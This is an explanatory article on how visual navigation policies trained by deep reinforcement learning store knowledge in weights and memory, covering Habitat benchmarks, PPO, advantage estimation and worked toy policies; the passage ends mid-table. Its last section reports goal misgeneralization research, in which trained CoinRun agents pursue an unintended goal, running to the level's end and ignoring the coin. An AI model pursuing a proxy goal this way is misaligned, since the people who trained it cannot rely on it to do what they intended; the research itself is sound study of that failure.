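# How visual navigation policies learned by deep reinforcement learning are encoded in neural networks, and how far they can be interpreted

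## From camera image to movement: the parts of a learned navigation policy

A visual navigation policy is a rule that turns data from a robot's camera or depth sensor into movement commands, such as "turn left" or "move forward 25 centimetres". Roboticists long wrote such rules by hand, but since the mid-2010s they have also used deep reinforcement learning to produce them. In this method, an agent (the program that controls a real or simulated robot) practises in simulated buildings, and an algorithm adjusts a neural network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Nobody specifies how the network should recognise a doorway or back out of a dead end. The trained agent's behaviour in these situations depends on the network's parameters, or weights, which are millions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards.

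The agent that Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained in *DD-PPO* reached its goal in 98% of test episodes, without a map and in homes it had never entered. They conjectured that the network exploits regularities in the floor plans of homes and offices. Interpretability research checks conjectures like this one by trying to state, in terms people can test, what information a network extracts from its inputs and how that information determines the action.

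### Observations, actions and rewards

At each step t, an agent receives an observation oₜ (for example, an image plus the goal) and returns an action aₜ. The simulator then moves the robot and computes a reward rₜ, a single number that scores the step. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulator that runs on 3D scans of buildings. Its agents had four actions: move forward 0.25 metres, turn left 10 degrees, turn right 10 degrees, and stop. The reward for each step was the reduction in the length of the route to the goal, in metres, minus 0.01 for the time spent, with a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal.

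Training uses reward to adjust the network's weights, but the trained policy usually runs without it. The agent in *Navigation with RF Cues* (2026), which combines camera images with radio signals, never receives its distance to the goal or its success as an input. One exception is the agent in *Vision-based Navigation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulhánek, Derner and colleagues, 2019), whose network receives the last reward as an input at the next step.

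The full state of the world would include the robot's exact position and that of every wall. A camera delivers far less. Kulhánek and colleagues give the example of a robot facing a wall: a great many positions in a building produce the same picture, or nearly the same. This is partial observability, and the usual remedy is to let the action depend on the whole history of the episode (one attempt at one goal) instead of the latest picture alone. The policy is then a function

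π_θ(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

the probability of each action given everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. The symbol θ stands for the complete list of weights.

### PointNav, ObjectNav and how researchers score them

By 2018 navigation papers used so many incompatible set-ups that a working group wrote common definitions, published in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Two of the tasks it describes have become standard. In PointNav the agent must reach given coordinates, such as a spot 5 metres north and 10 metres east of the start. This is trivial in an empty room but difficult when there are walls and furniture that the agent has no map of. In ObjectNav the agent must find an object of a given type, such as a refrigerator, so it also needs prior knowledge of what refrigerators look like and where people keep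 them.

The group insisted on an explicit stop action. An agent that passes the target without stopping has failed, because nothing in its behaviour shows that it got there other than by luck. The required distance from the target varies. Savva and colleagues required a stop within 0.2 metres of the PointNav goal and within 500 actions. *Stubborn* (2022) followed the ObjectNav rules of the Habitat Challenge, a public competition, which allow 1 metre. *LERR-Nav* (2026) sets the ObjectNav threshold at 0.1 metres, describes the target in free-form language and adds actions for looking up and down. A success rate, the share of episodes that reach the goal, therefore means little unless the rules are also given.

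Success rate also ignores wandering. Anderson and colleagues recommended weighting each success by the directness of the path, in a measure known as SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. Agents that behave very differently can get the same score. An agent that succeeds in half its episodes, taking the shortest path each time, scores 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary.

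SPL suits PointNav better than ObjectNav, although *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) still treats it and success rate as the standard ObjectNav measures. *StopWatch* (2026) points out that taking the shortest path to a refrigerator requires already knowing where it is, so an agent that has to search cannot match that path. It therefore adds a second score, which compares the agent with an expert program that explores the edges of the known area. Even in PointNav, a high SPL can hide odd behaviour. Wijmans and colleagues observe that on a 10-metre route, an agent can stray by up to a metre and still come within 10% of the ideal.

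### One step through a typical agent

Most agents that learn the whole path from sensor to movement consist of an image encoder, a memory, and output layers called heads. Naver Labs Europe, whose agent drives a physical robot through buildings in France and Korea, describes its version of this layout as relatively standard. Wijmans and colleagues published the layer sizes of their 2019 agent, so a reader can follow a single step through it in detail.

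The step begins with a depth or colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, which the network first averages down to 128 × 128. A convolutional encoder then slides small grids of weights across the image. Each grid responds to some local pattern, perhaps an edge, and its responses across the image form a new grid, called a channel. Later layers repeat the operation on the channels of earlier ones. This encoder is a ResNet-50, a 50-layer design from image recognition, or a larger variant. It outputs 128 channels of 4 × 4 values, or 2,048 numbers, which one further layer condenses into 512 features.

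The network receives the goal's location separately from the camera image, through an idealised position sensor called "GPS+Compass" in this literature. The sensor recomputes the distance d and the direction φ of the goal after every movement. The network receives d, cos φ and sin φ, because the angle would jump at one heading while its sine and cosine change smoothly. A small layer turns these three values into 32 numbers, and another 32 represent the previous action. In 2019, a colour-camera agent without this sensor reached an SPL of only 0.15 after 2.5 billion steps of practice, though later groups extended the strong results to more realistic sensors.

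All 576 numbers then go into a recurrent network, one that carries some of its own activations (the values it computes while running) from each step to the next. In general form the update is

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, g, aₜ₋₁),

where g is the goal and hₜ is the hidden state, the agent's memory after step t. The function f is in this case a two-layer LSTM, or long short-term memory network. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) summarises what LSTMs and most of their relatives do at each update: they rescale every element of the old memory and add new information to it. How much of an element survives depends on the current input and on the network's previous output, so the same picture can leave a lasting trace on one occasion and almost none on another. Some newer agents, among them the one in *Navigation with RF Cues*, use a transformer instead, which stores encodings of past observations and retrieves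 from them when it computes the next action.

Finally, the policy head converts the LSTM's output into four scores, one per action. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four. The agent acts according to those probabilities. A second head, the value head, estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, but the agent does not need it to choose actions at run time.

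### What a depth image supplies directly

A depth image gives the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. A PointNav agent needs to find little besides free space, and a depth image shows this almost directly, since large values ahead mean room to move. A colour image contains only brightness values, so the network must infer distance from perspective, texture and the usual size of objects. Colour also varies greatly from house to house. Savva and colleagues suspect that this variety makes it easier for a network to overfit by learning peculiarities of the training houses that are no use elsewhere.

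Their scores in unfamiliar buildings after 75 million training steps support this. The right-hand column below gives test scores from Wijmans and colleagues (2019), who trained for far longer, with larger encoders and on more buildings.

| Input besides position and goal | SPL after 75 million steps | SPL after much longer training |
|---|---|---|
| None ("blind") | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Colour image | 0.46 | 0.92 |
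| Depth image | 0.79 | 0.95 |

After 75 million steps of training, an agent with a colour camera did little better than a blind one. With more training, it came within 0.03 of the score of an agent with a depth camera, so colour images evidently contain the information the task needs. The main benefit of depth is that the network does not have to learn how to extract that information. An agent with no vision (the blind row) can get most of the way to a respectable score, so such a score is poor evidence that a network makes good use of its camera.

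The robot at Naver Labs Europe carries a colour camera and depth cameras. Software uses the depth cameras to compute the distance to the nearest obstacle in every direction. Analysis of the trained agent showed that it did not use the colour camera at all.

### The classical pipeline

Older navigation systems, many still in use, divide the job into modules. *Reinforcement Learning as a Robotics-Inspired Framework for Insect Navigation* (Lochner, Honerkamp and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual three. Mapping infers the layout of the surroundings from sensor data, localization estimates where the robot is in that layout, and planning works out a sequence of actions. Because a good map and an accurate position depend on each other, engineers generally solve mapping and localization together, an approach called SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). The result is often an occupancy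 map, a grid that marks which places are free and which are blocked.

A classical robot's separate modules make its actions easier to explain. If it turns away from an open door, an engineer can check whether the map marks the door as blocked. If the map is right, the fault lies in the position estimate or the planner, which the engineer can also inspect. An end-to-end network has no separate modules to inspect in this way. It has to learn implicitly how to convert successive views into spatial knowledge, as *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory* (2025) describes, and any resulting map-like information is latent, spread over activations in a format that no engineer chose.

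Learned policies are less transparent than hand-designed agents but perform better, though by a smaller margin than the first comparisons implied. After 75 million steps of practice, the depth agent tested by Savva and colleagues scored 0.79, while a SLAM-based agent scored 0.51. Had they stopped at 5 million steps, as earlier researchers did, the SLAM-based agent would have scored higher. A stronger hand-designed agent, which Wijmans and colleagues used for comparison, scored 0.89 against 0.95 for their learned agent. After repeated collisions, the hand-designed agent turns round and backs off 1.25 metres to bring the obstacle into view and map it. The learned agent gets round unseen obstacles with much less loss of time, using sequences of movements that nobody had to work out in advance.

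Many systems mix the two approaches. Lochner and colleagues describe networks whose memory is laid out as a grid, like a map, while training determines what each cell contains. Mixing is common in ObjectNav, where a plain encoder with a recurrent memory performed poorly, according to *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*. *LERR-Nav* maintains explicit maps, and its learned policy chooses among four navigation strategies. An observer can read such a system's maps directly, but the learned choice of strategy remains as opaque as any other network output.

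### Weights and hidden state

A trained agent's weights and activations determine what it does next. The weights stay the same at every step and in every building, while the activations, which include the hidden state, change from moment to moment. For recurrent neural networks (RNNs), *On Learning to Think* (2015) states that the "weight matrix of an RNN is its program". By that analogy, the hidden state is the program's working memory.

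In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) built a method on this separation. They trained a recurrent network on randomly generated mazes, each with a randomly placed target, and gave it several episodes in each maze. The hidden state carried over between episodes and was reset only when the maze changed. The best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the next, and the trained network did use information from earlier episodes. Its activations held the target's location in the current maze, while its weights held the general knowledge of how to search a maze and use what it found. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between general knowledge in slowly changing weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state.

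The phrase "encoded in the parameters" is ambiguous without this distinction, because it could refer to the rule for acting or to a map of the building around the robot. Every agent in this literature encodes its rule for acting in its parameters, but the parameters usually don't contain a map of the building. Training fixed them before the robot arrived, so any map of that building must be in the hidden state.

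The most direct evidence comes from blind agents. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained PointNav agents that sense only their own motion, with a memory that holds nothing from before the current episode. These agents reached the goal in about 95% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings. When the researchers limited the memory to the latest observation and left every weight in place, success fell to nearly zero. (The network had learned to depend on its memory, so the collapse shows that this policy needs one; a network trained without memory might do a little better.)

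But in the same study, the researchers trained another blind agent in only one building, with coordinates that stayed the same from episode to episode, and this agent did store the building in its weights. It memorised the shortest routes and always reached the goal there, but never in any other building. Zhu, Mottaghi and colleagues (2016), in *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately stored scene knowledge in the weights by giving each scene its own layers. They also noted that most earlier systems had the goal "hardcoded" in the parameters, so a new goal required retraining. They avoided this by supplying a picture of the target as an input.

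Where a policy stores a fact depends on whether that fact stays constant during training. The weights can encode a fact that is true in every training episode, whether it concerns one kitchen or kitchens in general. If a fact changes from episode to episode, the policy has to get it from the sensors and, if it matters later, keep it in the hidden state.

### A policy with nine weights

In a small enough policy a person can read the rule for acting straight off the weights. Take a robot with three depth readings, to the left, ahead and to the right, and three actions. It has no goal and no memory; all it can do is wander about without hitting things. Each action has three weights, and its score is the sum of each reading multiplied by the matching weight. Suppose that the readings are 1.0, 0.2 and 3.0 metres:

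| Action | Weight on left | Weight on centre | Weight on right | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Forward | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| Turn right | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.82 |

The score for turning right is 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8, which softmax converts to a probability of e^2.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0.4 + e^2.8), or about 0.82. Favoring a right turn is sensible because there is a wall just ahead and open space to the right.

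The weights reveal more than this one case. A little algebra shows that "forward" has the highest score exactly when the centre reading exceeds a third of the larger side reading, and that otherwise the robot favours the more open side. That is the complete policy, for every possible input. (Other weights would serve equally well: adding the same amount to all three entries in a column changes none of the probabilities.)

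An engineer can also use the weights to find a defect by hand, before the robot has moved. If the scene is ten times smaller, with readings of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.3 metres, the probabilities become 0.31, 0.30 and 0.38. The robot therefore acts almost at random in the tightest spaces, where a wrong move matters most.

The 2019 PointNav agent has far more weights than the toy policy. Its LSTM alone has 4 × 512 × (576 + 512) + 4 × 512 × (512 + 512) weights, about 4.3 million, and the encoder adds millions more. But their number is not the main obstacle to interpreting the agent. If every layer only multiplied its inputs by weights and added up the results, as the toy policy does, the layers' weight matrices could be multiplied together into a single table with one weight per pixel per action. One could print that table as four pictures, one per action, and look at them.

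Nonlinear layers prevent the collapse. A common kind of unit outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero when it is negative. The weights leading out of such a unit affect the result only when the unit is on, which depends on the image. Thirty such units allow up to 2³⁰ combinations of on and off, about a billion, each with its own table of effective weights. The policy head of the PointNav agent has the same form as the toy policy, with 512 weights for each of its four actions, but its 512 inputs are computed by the earlier layers and have no labels like "distance to the left".

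Memory adds another difficulty. Suppose the toy policy also keeps one remembered number, m, which halves at every step, grows by 1 after each right turn, and lowers the score for turning right by 2m. After a single right turn, m is 1, so the score drops from 2.8 to 0.8, and the same depth readings now make left and right equally likely, at 0.37 each. Working out the policy's response to a view now requires the value of m as well as the weights. This m is easy to interpret because it is a fading count of recent right turns. The two-layer LSTM carries 2,048 remembered numbers from step to step, and training does not label what any of them represent.

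## How reward training sets the weights

Before training, a navigation network's weights are random numbers and the agent moves aimlessly. In each round of training, the agent acts for a while with its current weights, the simulator records its observations, actions and rewards, and an algorithm uses this record to compute a small change to every weight. Large projects run tens of thousands of rounds. The finished policy is the accumulated result of these changes, and the form of a single change explains much of why the weights are hard to interpret.

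### The policy gradient and the advantage

Write sₜ for everything the agent has observed and done up to step t. After the agent takes action aₜ, a policy-gradient algorithm changes the weights by

Δθ = α · Âₜ · ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ).

The gradient, the last factor, lists for each weight how quickly the log-probability of the chosen action rises as that weight increases. The learning rate α sets the size of the change. Âₜ is an estimate of the advantage, which measures how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation:

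A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected after action a, and V(s) is the total expected when the agent chooses in its usual way. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In practice the algorithm averages this quantity over many steps before updating the weights.

The difficulty is that rewards come late. An agent may turn into the right corridor and reach the goal 60 steps afterwards, and the algorithm has to work out which of the 60 actions deserve the credit. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed the estimator that many navigation agents now use. It starts from the error in the value head's forecast at each step,

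δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where the discount γ makes later rewards count for a little less. Suppose the value head's estimate is 4.0 before a turn, the turn costs 0.01, and the estimate afterwards is 5.1. With γ = 0.99, δₜ is −0.01 + 5.05 − 4.0, or about +1, so the turn earns credit long before the agent gets to the goal. The estimator then adds the errors of later steps with shrinking weights:

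Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Wijmans and colleagues trained their 2019 PointNav agent with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. These settings give a forecast error 20 steps after an action a weight of 0.29, and one 50 steps after it a weight of 0.05. On long routes, credit for an early turn therefore depends mostly on whether the value head already assigns high values to promising positions.

### One update to the nine-weight policy

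The toy policy with three depth readings is small enough to work through a complete update by hand. The readings are again x = (1.0, 0.2, 3.0) metres, and the robot turns right, which had a probability of 0.82. Suppose the advantage is +1 and the learning rate is 0.1. For a policy of this form, the gradient update adds 0.1 × (1 − p) × x to the row of weights for the chosen action and subtracts 0.1 × p × x from every other row, where p is the probability of that row's action.

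| Action | Change to weight on left | Change to weight on centre | Change to weight on right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | −0.011 | −0.002 | −0.033 |
| Forward | −0.007 | −0.001 | −0.022 |
| Turn right | +0.018 | +0.004 | +0.055 |

One rewarded turn has changed all nine weights, including those for two actions the robot did not take. The probability of turning right in the same spot rises from 0.82 to 0.85.

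The larger a reading was, the more its weight changed, so the weight from the right-hand reading grew most. The algorithm did not test whether open space on the right was the reason the turn went well. The left-hand reading now also counts slightly in favour of turning right, only because it was positive. Later updates will tend to remove this accidental link if other experiences contradict it, but it will stay if the training buildings happen to support it.

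The update also changes how the policy behaves in places the robot has not visited. In the mirror image of this scene, with readings of 3.0, 0.2 and 1.0, turning left is the better choice, but the update raises the probability of turning right from 0.11 to 0.13. The policy is now slightly worse there, although it improved in the original scene.

Before the update, a simple rule described the policy: go forward if the centre reading exceeds a third of the larger side reading. Afterwards, "forward" scores higher than "turn right" only when the centre reading exceeds 0.36 times the right reading plus 0.009 times the left. The algorithm never stores an explicit rule. Any regularity someone later finds in the weights is a by-product of many changes like this one.

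### PPO and its clipped objective

Simulated camera images are expensive to produce, so researchers want to use each batch of experience more than once. But after the first update the experience comes from an outdated policy, and further steps on the same data can change the policy far too much. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is the usual remedy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, track the ratio between an action's probability now and its probability when the agent took it,

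ρₜ(θ) = π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

and maximise the average of

min( ρₜ Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ).

The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. If the toy robot's right turn has a positive advantage, this objective stops improving once the probability has risen by a fifth, from 0.82 to 0.98. For "forward", at 0.07, the limit is about 0.09, so a rare action needs many rounds of success to become common. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms makes the limit one-sided. If the probability of a good action has dropped by accident, the unclipped term is smaller, so the algorithm can still correct the mistake.

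*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* reports tests of clipping on seven simulated robots, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, and −0.39 without any limit on policy changes.

When the policy and value heads share layers, as they do in most navigation agents, the full objective has two more terms. One penalises errors in the value estimate. The other, an entropy bonus, rewards the policy for spreading probability over several actions, so that the agent keeps exploring.

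### How credit reaches the encoder and the memory

The toy policy's readings come from a sensor, but in a real agent they would be features that an encoder computes from an image. The same update then has to change the encoder's weights too. To do this, the algorithm uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to find how a small change in each weight would have affected the probability of the chosen action.

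For the right turn above, the gradient with respect to the three readings is (−0.11, −0.22, +0.18). The encoder's weights therefore change so that the same image would produce smaller left and centre values and a larger right one. The calculation doesn't compare these values with true distances, so training can produce a feature that resembles distance, exaggerates it, or mixes it with the colour of the carpet, if that feature leads to good actions.

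The value head also sends gradients into the layers it shares with the policy head. Kulhánek and colleagues recommend sharing these layers because both heads need the same low-level image filters. But sharing makes the features harder to interpret, since a feature in the shared layers may be there because it helps predict reward, and may have little influence on the choice of action.

Backpropagation assigns credit to memory in the same way, by working backward through time. Each hidden state depends on the one before, so backpropagation can continue from the action to the previous step's memory, to the image that shaped it, and to earlier steps. The gradient usually shrinks along the way. The toy policy's memory halves at every step, so a disturbance ten steps ago has about a thousandth of its original effect, and the gradient that reaches that step shrinks by the same factor. An LSTM can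 learn to let some elements of its memory decay more slowly, which also preserves the gradient.

Gradients also have a hard cut-off, because the software splits episodes into segments and does not carry gradients between them. Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, used segments of 50 or 75 steps. Wijmans and colleagues collected up to 128 steps at a time. If the agent passes a doorway that only matters 500 steps later, no gradient connects the two events. The agent may still remember the doorway if a way of storing information that helps within one segment also works over longer periods.

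### Sparse rewards and progress rewards

Zhu and colleagues trained their 2016 agent with a sparse reward of 10 for reaching the target view and −0.01 for every other step. The agent moved on a grid, in half-metre steps and quarter turns. A random walk in their simulated rooms took 2,744 steps on average to reach a target, so early in training nearly all the rewards the agent received were the same small penalty. After 100 million frames of training, it needed 211 steps on average, while the shortest paths averaged 17.6. A standard agent that learned each target separately needed 723 steps.

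Zhu and colleagues used an image encoder already trained to recognise photographs and kept its weights fixed, so reward set only the weights of the layers above it. In one analysis, distances between the agent's internal codes for pairs of views had a correlation of 0.62 with real distances in the room. This is evidence that the codes have a rough spatial layout, but a correlation cannot establish that the policy relied on that layout.

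Most later agents receive a progress reward like the one in Habitat. Wijmans and colleagues kept Habitat's step rewards, so an agent receives 0.24 for a 0.25-metre move along the best route, −0.01 for a turn on the spot, and −0.26 for a move in the wrong direction. They replaced the fixed bonus for success with 2.5 times the episode's SPL, which directly rewards short paths. The simulator measures progress along the walkable floor, using a floor plan that the agent never receives as an input. If the goal is behind a wall, stepping towards the wall may lose reward even though it brings the agent closer to the goal in a straight line.

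Schulman, Moritz and colleagues explain that, for any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′ leaves the advantage of every action unchanged. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, the added term equals the progress reward. In that ideal case, the progress reward does not change which policy is best. It does give the agent earlier feedback on a good turn, which can determine whether it learns the task at all when advantage estimates are noisy and training is limited.

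Reward can only teach a policy to respond to differences that its inputs contain. *GaussGym* (2025) describes a simulated robot that had to cross a field of obstacles and was penalised for entering a yellow patch on the floor. The policy with a colour camera learned to walk round the patch. The policy with only a depth camera was trained with the same penalty but walked straight through, because a flat patch is indistinguishable from the surrounding floor in a depth image.

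### Auxiliary losses

The reward is a single number per step, which is little information for training millions of weights. Auxiliary losses add more. Extra output layers predict some fact for which the simulator can supply the correct answer, and gradients from the prediction errors train the same encoder and memory that the policy uses. These layers play no part in choosing actions and can be removed after training.

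Mirowski and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in computer-generated mazes. Their agent had to predict a coarse depth map of 4 × 16 cells from its colour image, sorting each cell into one of eight distance bands. Some versions also predicted whether the agent had returned to an earlier location. The algorithm combined the gradients from reward and prediction in a weighted sum with adjustable coefficients. Scores in the table are percentages of a professional game player's score, averaged over the best five of 64 training runs.

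| Maze | No memory | LSTM | Two-layer LSTM with extra inputs and depth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 83 | 103 | 125 |
| Large, fixed goal | 47 | 91 | 116 |
| Small, goal moves between episodes | 58 | 61 | 91 |
| Large, goal moves between episodes | 40 | 33 | 59 |

The agent in the last column also received its own velocity, previous action and previous reward, so its advantage can't be attributed to depth prediction alone. A fairer comparison is between two agents with those same inputs and the same memory. In the large maze with a moving goal, depth prediction raised the area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and score, from 37 to 82. The agent without depth prediction also had its rewards capped, which it needed for stable training. The plain LSTM agent still scored lower after training on twice as many frames, with 90 points in that maze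 against 103 for the depth-predicting agent.

Predicting depth helped more than receiving it as an additional input. Mirowski and colleagues had argued in advance that it would, because a prediction target provides a correct answer at every step, whereas an extra input comes with no guidance on how to use it. The encoder can learn the shapes of walls and corridors from these answers much faster than from reward. Kulhánek and colleagues make a similar argument about the lowest layers of a deep network, where the gradient from reward is particularly noisy. They also had their agent label the objects in the picture of its target, because the network otherwise tends to ignore the target early in training.

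In the first column of the table, an agent with no memory got 83% of the human score in a maze that seems to require memory. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to follow walls, or that its encoder may have memorised the right reaction to each view of the one maze it practised in. The score fits either explanation. Researchers can find out which training conditions produce a skill by changing one at a time, as they have done for depth prediction and memory, but they have to examine the trained network to find out how it performs the skill.

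### Practice on a larger scale

In 2019 Wijmans and colleagues tested how well plain PPO could perform with enough training. Their system, DD-PPO, ran on 64 graphics processors. Each processor simulated four agents, computed a gradient from their experience, and averaged it with the gradients from the other 63 before any weights were updated. Processors simulating large buildings ran more slowly, so once 60% had finished a round, the system stopped the rest early. A full round covered about 33,000 steps and led to four updates, so training for 2.5 billion steps updated every weight about 300,000 times in under three days.

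The agent reached 90% of its final performance within 100 million steps but kept improving past a billion, so earlier studies had stopped training too soon. Training on 72 well-scanned homes gave an SPL of 0.92 in unfamiliar buildings, and adding 260 scans with holes and other defects raised it to 0.96, although the test buildings had no such defects. The researchers guess that bad scans make the learned features more robust.

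They also used a blind agent for a rough test of their conjecture about regular floor plans. On routes of 20 to 25 metres, it had an SPL of 0.3, compared with 0.95 for an agent with a depth camera. General knowledge of buildings may explain success on short trips, but on long ones most of the sighted agent's performance clearly depended on its camera.

### The strongest navigators of 2025 and 2026

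PointNav with a perfect position sensor is no longer a useful test, and *VLD* (Milikic, Patel and Frey, 2025) describes it as largely solved. Recent work concentrates on harder tasks, such as finding a place from a photograph, finding a named object or following a written instruction. Most leading systems use reward to train only part of the network, or to refine a network already trained by another method.

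An experiment at Naver Labs Europe helps to explain why. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf trained agents to find the place shown in a photograph, each for 500 million steps under identical conditions. An agent has to compare the photograph with its current view to work out which way to go. A large encoder designed for such comparisons succeeded in 0% of attempts when it learned from reward alone, but in 82% when it had first learned to estimate the relative position of two cameras. A much smaller encoder, which receives the two pictures stacked together as one, reached 83% from reward alone when the simulator let robots slide along walls, but only 45% when it did not. Encoders that process the two pictures separately stayed below 15% with or without sliding. Reward can therefore produce an ability to compare images, but apparently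 only a weak one, and only in networks whose layout makes the comparison easy.

Milikic and colleagues avoid the problem by not using the goal image in reward training. They train one network on about 3,000 hours of video to estimate how many steps separate two views. Separately, they use PPO to train a policy in simulation, giving it the true distance to the goal with artificial errors that imitate those of the video-trained network. Combined after training, the two succeeded in 76% of episodes in the Gibson buildings and 59% in the larger HM3D set. Policies trained with ordinary random errors did better than this one when given distances from the simulator, but fell to 12% and 5% when given the video-trained network's estimates. They had come to depend on one particular kind of error, which their high training scores did not reveal.

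*Beyond Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared agents for object search that had the same fixed image and text encoders and differed only in their memory. After training with both imitation and reinforcement learning, the agents looked for objects by name, including kinds of object that were absent from training. The average success rate was 26.7% with a recurrent memory, 30.1% with the best transformer, and 36.4% with the paper's own design, a form of linear attention that keeps a fixed-size table of numbers and updates it at every step. Giving the transformers a longer history of observations did not help. The recurrent agent found 39% of targets from familiar categories but only 12% from new ones.

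Other systems add reward training after an earlier stage of training. *RoamFlow* (2026) first imitates paths from a planning program, then trains with PPO and a penalty of 0.1 for each collision. *X-NavDP* (2026) improves a pre-trained policy that proposes a whole path at a time. The robot follows each path for three seconds, and training treats the total reward over that period as the result of a single action, so it divides credit among far fewer decisions. *Robostral Navigate* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model after supervised training, and reports the best results so far on two standard tests of following written directions.

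Reinforcement learning does not give the best result on every navigation test. *AnyImageNav* (2026) needs no training for the task. It computes the geometry of the goal picture and succeeds in 93.1% of Gibson episodes, 0.2 points ahead of the best learned agent in its comparison. *SkillNav* (2026), also without task training, finds 76% of objects in a version of the HM3D test with easier targets than Zhang and colleagues used.

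This mixture affects how the features of these newer agents can be interpreted. The encoder of a 2019 PointNav agent learned its features from reward, either directly or through the value estimate, whereas a fixed, pre-trained encoder learned its features before the agent began training, and the policy may never use some of them.

### Comparing encoders across tasks and buildings

If reward shapes the encoder, an agent that looks for refrigerators should develop different visual features from one that looks for sofas. Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*. They randomly divided the objects in a scanned apartment into two halves and trained several agents on each half, each for about 61 million steps. Then they showed all the encoders the same images and compared the activations.

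The researchers compared the networks using a form of canonical correlation analysis, which searches for the weighted combinations of units in one network that best match combinations in the other. Comparing unit by unit would be misleading, because rotating or stretching a layer's outputs does not change the agent's behaviour if the next layer's weights reverse the operation, and there is no reason to expect units to match between two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights. As a baseline, the researchers used the distance between agents trained on the same objects from different random starting weights.

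Encoders trained on different objects differed no more than encoders trained on the same objects. The same was true in four more environments, with a second type of encoder, and for PointNav agents trained in differently arranged versions of one apartment. As this similarity suggests, an agent given a fixed encoder trained on one half of the objects learned the other half faster than an agent starting from scratch.

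The tasks were very similar, as Wijmans, Straub and colleagues acknowledge, with the same rooms and actions and only the targets changed. Evidence from less similar tasks supports the same conclusion, but less directly. The 2019 DD-PPO study moved a PointNav encoder, with its weights fixed, to two new tasks: getting as far as possible from the start, and visiting as many places as possible. It worked much better than an encoder trained to classify photographs. So the features learned through navigation seem to suit movement through buildings in general. The training signal still matters. In *DeRep* (2026), PPO policies did better in all six test conditions with depth encoders that had learned which places a robot can reach than with encoders that had only learned to reproduce the depth image.

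Successful transfer can also be a weaker result than it looks. In the object-search experiments, the researchers explain that they had to put about 80% of the network's weights in the encoder. With more of the weights in the policy, the network could learn the task even with an encoder whose weights were random and frozen.

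## What can be inferred from behaviour alone

Researchers can study a trained policy without examining its weights or activations, by choosing what the agent observes and recording what it does. What they can learn this way depends on the scenes they choose. Suppose an agent learned to find refrigerators in homes where the refrigerator was always the tallest white object in the kitchen. "Stop beside the refrigerator" and "stop beside the tallest white object in the kitchen" then lead to the same actions and reward in every training episode. Testing the agent in more homes of this kind can't show which rule it follows, but testing it in a home with a black refrigerator and a tall white cupboard can.

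Two policies differ only if some history of observations and actions leads them to different action probabilities, and a test can distinguish them only if it includes such a history. The tester therefore needs a guess about what the alternative policy might be.

### Goals that coincide during training

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presents the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The agents were PPO policies without memory, trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated game levels. The games show the world from the side or from above, not from the agent's own viewpoint.

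In CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game, the agent starts on the left and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Researchers then tested the agent with the coin in random places. The agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often, so a raw count of coins is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* on 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent touched the coin in 59.1% of them, while a program that chose at random between running and jumping to the right touched it in 55.5%. They think the small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

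Langosco and colleagues obtained similar results in three maze games, including a cheese maze that later became the subject of a detailed internal study.

| Task | True throughout training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Usually ran to the end |
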